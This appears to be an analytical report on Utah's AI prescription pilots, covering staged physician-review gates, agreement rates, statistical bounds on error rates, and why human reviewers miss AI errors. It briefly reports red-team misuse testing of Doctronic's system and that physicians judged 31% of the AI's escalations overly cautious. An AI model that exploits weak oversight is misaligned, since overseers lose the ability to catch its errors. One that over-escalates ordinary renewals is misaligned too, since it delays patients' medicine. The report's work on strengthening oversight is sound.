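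Sources conflict on how much review the second stage of Doctronic's pilot requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review every case for the next 1,000 patients. A 10% sample would cover only about 100 of them.

A more serious gap in the contract is that it sets no minimum rate at which physicians must agree with Doctronic's AI, although Doctronic must measure that rate. The AI office says a clinical AI tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before physicians reduce their review. Without a set minimum, the company and the state can look at the result before deciding whether it is good enough.

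The original gate was also weak because it counted all drugs together. The first list had 192 drugs, so if each of the 250 patients renewed one, physicians would see an average of 1.3 renewals per drug. Commonly prescribed drugs would take up most of the reviews, and some drugs might get none. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups match the nine classes in the contract's drug list, physicians will review 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a limit of 250 per class in January, but the contract contained only the overall total.

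This is a clear improvement, but a group can still contain very different drugs. The cardiovascular class originally included both common blood-pressure tablets and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms and which the state later removed. The AI could have passed that gate almost entirely on blood-pressure renewals.

Legion's gates are stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, so at most four disagreements are allowed. In the next 1,000, the limit is nine. The higher standard makes sense at this stage because the pharmacy may already have given the patient the drug by the time a physician disagrees. Legion's AI may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania,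 severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

Nolla's pilot differs because its AI makes the initial treatment decision. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreement, explains that the app scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs taken at five angles, then chooses a drug from a short list. HealthDay (2026) reports that the list has eight drugs and that one physician reviews the early prescriptions. The law firm and the AI office both say that two physicians do, so HealthDay is probably wrong about the number of reviewers. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying that the second stage covers about 500 patients. Other reports give 400, which would make 500 the total for the first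 two stages.

Having two physicians review every case is a good design because it also shows how often physicians disagree with each other, which a single reviewer can't show. If two physicians disagree on 8% of acne cases, an AI that disagrees with each of them on 6% is doing fairly well.

Nolla's rule on missed hard stops is also the most useful gate in the three pilots. The AI must not prescribe to anyone who, for example, is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Under this rule, a single miss prevents the company from advancing, whereas a high agreement rate could hide that miss among many easy cases. The rule works only if the reviewers have the necessary information. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, both physicians may approve the prescription and nobody will count it as a miss.

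The 95% agreement gate is less demanding. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's claim that its system had already agreed with physicians in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. The pilot can still test whether that result holds for real patients, but the company would pass even if the agreement rate were slightly lower.

### Doctronic's first five months

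In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. The first or second physician considered 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.

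The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians thought 69% of these escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The first stage was originally due to cover 250 patients, so there may have been only a couple of hundred cases. Without the number, readers can't tell whether the 3% of renewals that neither physician accepted amounts to two patients or twenty.

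At these rates, if there were 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewal in 720 and escalate 280. The first physician would accept 655 of the 720 recommendations and question 65, and a second physician would accept about 43 of those 65. Physicians would agree with 193 of the 280 escalations. On first review, they would therefore agree with the AI in 848 cases, or about 85%.

Doctronic would pass Nolla's gate but fail Legion's if managers used the 97% figure. It would fail both at 91%, and by a wide margin at 85%. None of these agreement rates measures accuracy. A physician who asks for a blood test, for example, has not necessarily found an error.

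The 97% agreement rate is the least informative of these figures. A second physician reviewed a recommended renewal only if the first had questioned it, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had accepted, and had wanted more information on 5% of them, another 33 renewals would have been in doubt. The share that every reviewing physician accepted on first reading would then have been about 86%. The 5% is hypothetical, and the real rate is unknown because no second physician reviewed those renewals.

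The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, so they were judging their employer's product, and their agreement rate will help determine whether the company can expand. This conflict of interest doesn't mean they were dishonest, and the company's physicians have their own reasons to avoid approving a dangerous renewal. The reviewers also relied on information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient about recent dizziness, a physician reading the file might not have known to ask about it.

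In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, officials responded to doubts about agreement by writing that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This kind of comparison is fair, since physicians often disagree and no AI can match all of them, but it requires two physicians to judge the same ordinary cases independently. The published account describes second opinions only on renewals that the first physician had questioned, and most of those second physicians overruled the first. Those cases are a poor sample for estimating how often physicians normally agree. Even a good match wouldn't show that the AI was safe, because two physicians and an AI can all overlook the same missing blood test.

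In the same slides, officials described the risk in the disagreements as generally mild. Doctronic had supplied the early ratings itself, using a published scale, and had rated none of its reported cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, which could address the most obvious conflict of interest, but the AI office reports no findings from it in its October 2026 FAQ. Only recalculating the agreement rates would leave the main problem unsolved. Having independent physicians review a random sample of approved renewals, with the patients' full medical records, would be much more useful.

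The state welcomed the AI's excess caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Unnecessary escalations do less harm than unsafe renewals, but they take up physicians' time and may delay a patient's medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The company would then need to check the newly approved kinds of cases separately, because the AI had previously flagged a reason not to approve them.

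### The dispute over low risk

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the pilot had begun. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a new clinical decision, in which a clinician may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works.

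The state refused the next day. Officials noted in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal, and concluded that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks.

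This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it relies on a safeguard the state intends to remove. The Board worried about the AI authorising renewals without clinical oversight. Safe results in the first stage cannot resolve that concern, because a physician could still stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

In its memorandum two weeks later, the AI office argued that ordinary renewals are often less careful than critics assume. Physicians covering for colleagues work through queues of requests with little review of each one, and telehealth services renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they cannot see. Utah already lets pharmacists issue an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug from their own records, without the prescriber's permission. The office also cited an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed to about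 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The AI can prevent only some of these, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

The office acknowledged that its comparison had limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine them, whereas Doctronic's AI has a text conversation and a record of dispensed drugs. The office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers.

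The office's reassurance about the drug list is less convincing. It says that full medical records would add only modest protection because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But elsewhere in the memorandum it explains why kidney tests matter for metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests for statins, which lower cholesterol, and both are on the list. It also proposes requiring current laboratory results before Doctronic renews apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

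Prescription renewals are too broad a category to call low-risk. The original list ran from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner. Someone who takes an unnecessary vitamin for another 90 days will probably come to no harm, but someone who keeps taking a blood thinner after developing signs of internal bleeding may die. Refusing to renew the blood thinner without prescribing a replacement may also lead to a stroke.

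The American Medical Association objects more generally to AI prescribing without a physician. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in January that this posed serious risks, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Concerns included that an AI might miss subtle signs or drug interactions and that people with substance use disorders might manipulate it. Oskowitz has called Doctronic's system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the company's evidence does not support so strong a claim. In its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study did not cover renewals, and agreement with a physician cannot show that an AI is safer than one.

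An outside team also tested whether people could deliberately misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page with an update after about three months, officials responded that the pilot's safeguards greatly reduced the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team was testing for deliberate misuse rather than typical use. The findings will also matter more once renewals can reach a pharmacy before a physician sees them.

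According to the same update, neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company has to report only harm it becomes aware of. A patient who falls after months on a blood-pressure tablet that is too strong may never connect the fall with the renewal. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

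Nolla makes a simpler case for acne creams. According to HealthDay, its chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and that people can already buy some of the drugs without a prescription. Nolla's AI may not prescribe tablets, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Whyte still said he didn't think AI tools could meet the high standards needed to practise medicine on their own.

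Nolla has the better argument on the severity and reversibility of harm, since a patient whose skin peels can stop using the cream. But its AI has a harder task than Doctronic's, because no physician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and it could mistake another skin condition for acne. Nolla's weekly check-ins should catch some of these mistakes, since staff move patients who are not improving to a clinician. Doctronic's contract includes no comparable routine follow-up, even though some of its drugs can do much more damage.

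### What the state changed, and where the pilots stand

The state kept Doctronic's pilot running but tightened it. Officials' slides to the Board mentioned one removed drug, but the later FAQ names two, flecainide and butalbital (a sedative used in headache tablets). By the FAQ's count, 190 of the original 192 drugs remain.

The AI office's memorandum also proposed new checks for several of the remaining drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, all of which can cause bleeding, the AI would ask about bruising, other signs of bleeding, recent painkillers and planned procedures. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at around day 90 and twice a year after that. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the office wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

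These rules are sensible but cover too few drugs. The list also includes ticagrelor, which is in the same class as clopidogrel, and several other diuretics, such as furosemide and torsemide, but the memorandum has no equivalent checks for them. The office seems to have started from the drugs that critics named instead of going through the list class by class.

The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their medical records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record the reason when a patient declines. It did not require the company to obtain the records because it was concerned about access. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. This compromise keeps the service available to people who have no records to share, but it also lets patients with important records decline to share them, which makes more sense for a hay fever tablet than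 for a blood thinner.

Relations with the Board have improved. The Board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office, and Nolla met the Board before its launch. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the Board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. This arrangement reduces the conflict of interest that weakened Doctronic's early results, and the state should consider it for the other pilots.

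Nolla began treating patients on 5 October 2026. The state had approved it alongside August AI, which will renew drugs for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which will offer pelvic-floor therapy. Doctronic's first 12 months ended later in October. At that point the AI office still said it had to decide on any extension, and it recorded no move to a second stage by Doctronic, Legion or Nolla. Reports from early November mention none either. Doctronic therefore appears to have spent its whole first year with physicians approving every renewal, and the state has yet to publish any results from renewals issued before a physician saw them.

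## How many reviewed cases justify reducing review?

Utah plans to let physicians stop approving every prescription in advance once the AI has done well enough. Legion Health's physicians can stop after 250 requests. Whether 250 is enough depends on how low the error rate has to be and how many errors the physicians overlook.

### When reviewers find no errors

If reviewers check 250 cases and find no errors, the AI may be excellent or it may have been lucky. A system that gets one case in 200 wrong would still have about a 29% chance of making no errors in 250 cases.

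To see how bad the system could be, call its true error rate *p*. The chance that it gets one case right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. For 250 cases, the rule gives 3/250, or 1.2%, and solving the equation exactly gives 1.19%.

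Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed their operations had caused no deaths. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None reported damage to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or death, but the true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

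The 1.2% is an upper bound, so the true error rate may be much lower. Eypasch and colleagues point out that a small series has a higher bound than a large one because it contains less evidence, not because the operation is more dangerous.

### When the gate allows some disagreements

Legion's first gate allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, since physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98%.

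Suppose physicians would disagree with the AI on 3% of requests in the long run, so it doesn't meet the standard. It could still pass by luck. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *k* disagreements in 250 independent cases:

*chance of k disagreements = C(250, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ*

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 250. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four disagreements are 0.05%, 0.38%, 1.47%, 3.75% and 7.17%. They add up to 12.8%, so this system would pass about 13% of the time.

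Raising the disagreement rate in the formula from 3% to 3.6% lowers the chance of passing to 5%. A system that just passes, with four disagreements, therefore has an upper bound of about 3.6% on its disagreement rate, three times the bound for a system with no disagreements. The state could say with 95% confidence only that physicians would agree with the system at least 96.4% of the time.

Legion's second gate, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, is stronger. Passing it puts an upper bound of about 1.6% on the true disagreement rate. A system with a true rate of 3% would average 30 disagreements and almost certainly fail.

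Nolla's first gate is much weaker on agreement. If each of its first 100 patients gets one prescription, the gate allows up to five disagreements, and with five, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 10%. The gate's ban on missed hard stops also proves less than it seems to, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can show whether the AI misses them. Suppose only ten of the 100 patients are pregnant or have another such condition, and the AI catches all ten. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate, so the AI could be missing a quarter of such patients.

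### When reviewers miss errors

So far, the calculations have treated disagreements as if they were errors. If reviewers miss some errors and never reject a correct output, then:

*observed disagreement = error rate × catch rate*

If the AI gets 4% of cases wrong and physicians catch 45% of its errors, they will disagree with it in 4% × 45% = 1.8% of cases, so the agreement rate will be 98.2%. With perfect reviewers, it would be 96%.

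The table shows how often a system would pass Legion's first gate with perfect reviewers and with reviewers who catch 45% of errors.

| True error rate | Chance of passing if reviewers catch every error | Chance of passing if reviewers catch 45% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 89% | 99% |
| 2% | 44% | 92% |
| 3% | 13% | 75% |
| 4% | 3% | 53% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 34% |

An agreement gate can therefore reward lax review. A company whose AI has a 4% error rate would almost always fail with excellent physicians, but would pass more than half the time with inattentive ones. The company could benefit from this even unintentionally. If it pays its physicians per case, or gives them a long queue at the end of the day, they may catch fewer errors and the AI will seem to improve.

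The state can correct for missed errors by dividing the upper bound by the catch rate, which it can measure by planting known errors among the cases. At a catch rate of 45%, the bound for 250 cases with no disagreements rises from 1.2% to 2.7%, and the bound for four disagreements rises from 3.6% to 8%.

False alarms make an AI look less accurate than it is. Suppose an AI gets 1% of cases wrong, and its physicians catch every error but also question 2% of the correct decisions. They will disagree with the AI in about 3% of cases, and it will usually fail the agreement gate. Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of recommended renewals, so a strict gate would have penalised the company for their caution as well as for any errors its AI made.

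### When the harm is rare

Some errors are so harmful that even a very low rate matters. Suppose the AI causes a serious injury once in every 5,000 renewals. The chance that at least one such case appears among *n* renewals is:

*1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ*

The chance of seeing at least one case of the harm is about 5% in 250 renewals and 22% in the 1,250 that physicians review in Legion's first two stages. Physicians would therefore most likely finish both stages without seeing a case.

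Reviewing a sample afterwards doesn't help much. If the AI then issues 10,000 renewals and physicians review a random 10%, there is an 86% chance that at least one injury occurs among the 10,000, but only an 18% chance that the sample contains one. If physicians recognise 45% of such cases, the chance that they find one falls to about 9%.

About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Even if all of the planned first 250 patients had used the service by then, and any serious incident would have been reported, the upper bound on the rate of serious incidents would be 1.2%, which is 60 times the rate in this example.

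By the rule of three, it would take 15,000 cases without an injury to bring the upper bound on the injury rate down to one in 5,000. For rare harms, it is usually better to work out how the harm could happen and prevent it. The state didn't need to count injuries from flecainide, the heart-rhythm drug, before taking it off Doctronic's list.

### What breaks the calculation

All these bounds assume the cases are independent, and in Utah some of them won't be. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. This matters more now that Doctronic's gate counts prescriptions instead of patients. One person could renew a blood-pressure tablet and a statin, and both would count towards the 250 for heart drugs. If that person forgot to mention kidney disease, the AI might get both renewals wrong for the same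 reason. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients, and errors depended entirely on the patient, the upper bound on the error rate after a clean record would be 2.4% instead of 1.2%.

Allowing repeated attempts also weakens a gate. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% has a 13% chance of passing Legion's first gate on a single attempt. If the company can retry with fresh batches of 250, the system's chance of passing at least once rises to 34% after three attempts and 50% after five.

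Doctronic's gate is especially open to this problem because it has no set pass mark. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials told the Medical Licensing Board that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second stage. Officials also receive monthly reports from Doctronic, and if they wait for one that looks good enough, they will be more likely to advance a system that did well that month by chance. The state should fix the number of cases in advance and include earlier batches in the total unless the company has changed the system in a way that justifies starting again.

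Cases reviewed before an update may not show how the updated system performs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic allows the company to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and to update its guidelines regularly. Suppose the company makes a major update after 150 clean cases and then has another 100. Only the last 100 directly test the new version, so the upper bound for that version is 3%. According to TechTarget, Mello has also warned that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption, with less scrutiny than it received at first.

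The first 150 cases are still useful, since the company can run the new version on the old records and compare the decisions. But this only partly replaces new cases. If the new version includes a question about dizziness that the old one didn't, the old records won't contain the patient's answer.

A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group of cases. Suppose 225 of 250 cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 25 are hard, with an error rate of 12%. On average there will be about four errors, three of them in the hard cases. With perfect reviewers, the system would still pass Legion's first gate roughly 60% of the time, despite its error rate on hard cases.

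The same thing could happen within one of Doctronic's drug groups. The contract's "Inflammation/Pain" class includes cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, and prednisone, a steroid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy thought prednisone risky enough to propose that long-term users see a physician at day 60 and every quarter after that. If only five of the group's 250 prescriptions are for prednisone and the AI gets all five right, the upper bound on its error rate for prednisone is 45%. Five prescriptions are too few to justify removing pre-release review for that drug.

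### Better gates

To show that physicians would disagree with an AI less than 2% of the time, a state should base its threshold for reducing review on the upper confidence bound of the disagreement rate, not on the observed rate. With 250 cases, this means allowing at most one disagreement, and a good system with a true rate of 1% would pass only 29% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the state could allow 12 disagreements with the same confidence, and the same system would pass about 79% of the time. Requiring more cases therefore protects companies with good systems as well as patients.

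Severe errors need a separate limit. Legion's first gate counts four requests for a recent blood test the same as four antidepressant renewals for patients with signs of mania, but the renewals should stop the pilot. Someone outside the company should grade the disagreements. Since even 250 cases without a severe error can't rule out a severe error rate of 1%, the state also needs to hear about harm quickly. Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Doctronic's contract requires reports of harm but sets no such deadline.

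The state should also check decisions against what happens to patients later. In its second stage, Doctronic has to measure how often pharmacists and patients ask for a physician, which may reveal problems that its reviewers missed. But the contract schedules a systematic review of clinical outcomes for the third stage, when physicians will check only 5–10% of renewals. It would be better to contact the first 250 patients a month or two after their renewals, ask about side effects and hospital visits, and use the answers to decide whether to reduce physician review.

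Comparing reviewers' findings can show how many errors they miss. Suppose two physicians independently review the same 1,000 renewals. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 16, and eight appear on both lists. The first physician caught eight of the second's 16, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If so, the 20 errors she found are half the total, and there are about 40. Together the physicians found 28, so they both missed about 12.

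This estimate assumes that the physicians' mistakes are unrelated. But both are likely to miss an error if the crucial fact is absent from the file, so the real total is probably higher. The state could try this calculation on Nolla's first 100 patients. If the AI gets 4% of them wrong, though, there will be only about four errors, too few to give a useful catch rate.

A pilot also needs a rule for restoring full review. The schedule in Doctronic's contract only reduces review. Suppose physicians sample 100 renewals a month and return to checking every case if they find at least four errors. If they catch every error and the true error rate is 1%, they will return to full review by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate rises to 5%, they will do so within a month about 74% of the time. If they catch only 45% of errors at that higher rate, the chance falls to 19%, so the state also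 has to keep checking the reviewers.

The company should not decide alone when its AI has done well enough to reduce human review. Two newer Utah participants, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

### When weaker evidence is enough

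Applying these calculations strictly would stop most useful pilots. To show that fewer than one in 5,000 renewals causes an injury, physicians would have to review 15,000 renewals without finding an injury. At five minutes each, that would take 1,250 hours. At $4 per renewal, Doctronic would collect $60,000, or $48 for each hour of review. Many companies, including some with safe products, would give up before they could prove that their product was safe.

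Waiting can also harm patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that "friction" in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem of people not taking their medicine. That is a company's estimate and includes people who can't afford the drug, but some patients surely stop treatment because renewing a prescription is too much trouble.

Upper bounds can make these decisions worse if officials treat them as best estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be cautious may backfire in later decisions, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose 0.5% of patients who can't get a renewal come to serious harm, while the AI has harmed none of its first 250. An official who uses the AI's upper bound of 1.2% will conclude that going without the drug is safer. This compares the worst plausible case for the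 AI with the average case for going without the drug. Even someone who first considered every possible rate of harm equally likely would now expect a rate of about 0.4%, and would choose the AI.

Combining several upper bounds makes the problem worse. An agency might multiply the worst plausible error rate of its assistant by the worst plausible miss rate of its clerks. Both rates are unlikely to be that bad, so the product is more pessimistic than either bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this as a shortcoming of the rule of three, along with the difficulty of using the rule to compare an option that has had no failures with one that has had some.

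Evidence from before the pilot should count too. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. Because these were the company's own tests, they shouldn't count as 10,000 live patients. But suppose the state confirmed that they had produced no severe errors and counted them as 500 live cases. After 250 clean cases in the pilot, the upper bound would be 3/750, or 0.4%, instead of 1.2%. People could reasonably argue for a different figure, but debating it openly is better than ignoring the tests.

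The amount of evidence needed depends mostly on how much harm the remaining errors would do. For the invented agency, 250 reviewed replies about opening hours without an error are plenty. In the worst plausible case, the assistant would get 1.2% of its 400 daily replies wrong, so about five people a day might make a wasted trip. They would soon discover the mistake, and the agency could apologise and correct it. Weaker evidence is reasonable for acne creams for similar reasons, provided the hard stops work.

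The same record would not justify releasing replies that tell people they can't claim a benefit without prior review, because errors in these replies can go unnoticed, and five a day would add up to about 100 a month. Utah should make the same distinction within Doctronic's list. It could let physicians stop approving vitamin D renewals in advance after 250 cases without an error, but still require them to approve every blood thinner renewal until it knows what has happened to the patients who take the drug.

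## Which errors do reviewers miss, and why?

The calculations for Utah's gates used an invented catch rate of 45%. Real catch rates vary with the reviewer and the kind of error. A clerk will almost always notice a reply that stops mid-sentence, but may well miss a deadline that is a year out of date. Nobody can tell from a single reply whether an assistant gives some groups worse answers than others.

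### What a reviewer would need to see

The table sorts errors at the invented agency by what a clerk would need in order to notice them.

| Kind of error | Example | What the clerk needs | Can careful review of one draft catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | The reply breaks off halfway | The draft | Yes |
| Silent error | The reply confidently gives last year's deadline | The current rule, and a reason to look it up | Yes, if the clerk checks the date |
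| Omission | The reply names the right form but leaves out the fee waiver | Knowledge of what a full reply contains | Yes, if the clerk thinks of the waiver |
| Fact absent from the screen | The person has an open appeal in another system | Access to that system | Only if the clerk can look there |
| Pattern across cases | People with foreign names hear about the hardship fund less often | Many replies, sorted by group | No |
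| Later harm | The person gives up on an online form and loses a payment | Contact with the person weeks later | No |

These kinds of error overlap, since most omissions are also silent. But an omission is usually harder to find than a false statement. A clerk who reads a wrong deadline has a date to check, but nothing in the text points to a missing fee waiver.

When reviewers miss an error because they lack a fact, the gap is sometimes easy to fix. If the agency lets clerks see the appeals system, an attentive clerk can catch a reply that ignores an appeal. But if the person never mentioned that they had moved house, and no record shows it, even a careful clerk can't catch the resulting error.

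Reviewers can miss errors that appear only as a pattern across many outputs, because each output can be acceptable on its own. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models for bias in screening job applicants, using 24,024 paired postings for each model. It compared the results with an earlier field experiment at 108 large US companies, which had found a gap of 1.6 percentage points between comparable applicants. A screening tool with a gap of that size might accept 25% of one group and 23.4% of the other. A reviewer who read 100 applications from each group would, by chance, see the disadvantaged group accepted more often over a third of the time.

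Reading every case can distract reviewers from patterns. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. They often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about trying to work out where the AI was weak and looking for mistakes there.

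A reply that contains no mistake can still lead to harm later. The agency's assistant might correctly send someone to an online form when nobody at the agency knows she has no internet connection at home. A clerk who compares the draft with the guidance will rightly approve it. The agency will learn of the harm only if the person complains or somebody contacts her afterwards.

### How programmers missed silent errors

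In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people catch silent errors in an AI agent's work. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt so that the code was correct in two tasks, silently wrong in two and visibly broken in two.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to pass automatic checks before moving on. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. The silently wrong code passed the checks, and the visibly broken code failed them, with a comment pointing out the problem.

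One task was to add up what members of an organisation owed, subtracting any refunds. The faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, or by reading the code closely.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. The next table shows what went wrong in the other 43.

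| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant had done more than the minimum checking, but the check usually could not have revealed the defect. In a pilot, managers can easily record whether a reviewer opened the source document or asked the assistant a question, but neither action shows that the reviewer looked at the right thing.

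Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated it at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures (79%), and were only slightly more confident when they had succeeded. An agency that asked clerks to escalate the drafts they felt unsure about would miss most errors of this kind.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked a little better. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, since people who generally gave high ratings were no more thorough than people who gave low ones.

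Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defects they found, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have prevented the failures. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

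A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visibly broken task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. One good result may have been enough to restore their trust. However, those 11 cases came from just six people, all of whom encountered the silent defect last in each round of three tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they describe it as suggestive, which seems right. Across the whole study, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

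Participants caught 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them their first-round results. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of the defects those checks exposed. The feedback may have caused the improvement, but practice could have too, and the two effects can't be separated because everyone received the feedback.

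The overall rate of 39% shouldn't be used as an estimate for any other setting. Participants were aged 19 to 35 and mostly had intermediate programming skills. The tasks were short and artificial, and one participant said they felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed the refund error in 75% of cases, but only 8% fixed code that wrongly merged two classes when one started just as the other ended. On the other hand, four of every six tasks contained a fault. Reviewers in a decent pilot would see far fewer faults, which would give them less reason to stay suspicious.

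### How a recommendation changes the reviewer's judgement

Participants in that study had to find errors in code they had not written. Automation bias can also make reviewers ignore evidence against a recommendation or stop looking for it. Another problem is anchoring, in which a first answer can pull later judgements towards it. Suppose a draft at the agency gives a deadline of 30 June, but a recent notice has moved it to 31 May. A clerk writing from scratch would have to find out the date, but a clerk who reads the draft starts from 30 June.

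The draft also narrows the clerk's search. She opens the page it cites, finds 30 June there and stops, so she never sees the notice. Even if she has doubts, she can approve the draft with a click, while rejecting it means finding the notice, rewriting the reply and perhaps explaining to her manager why she is behind.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Workload has a similar effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. In the aviation, medical and military studies they reviewed, people were especially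 likely to skip independent checks when they already had a lot to think about.

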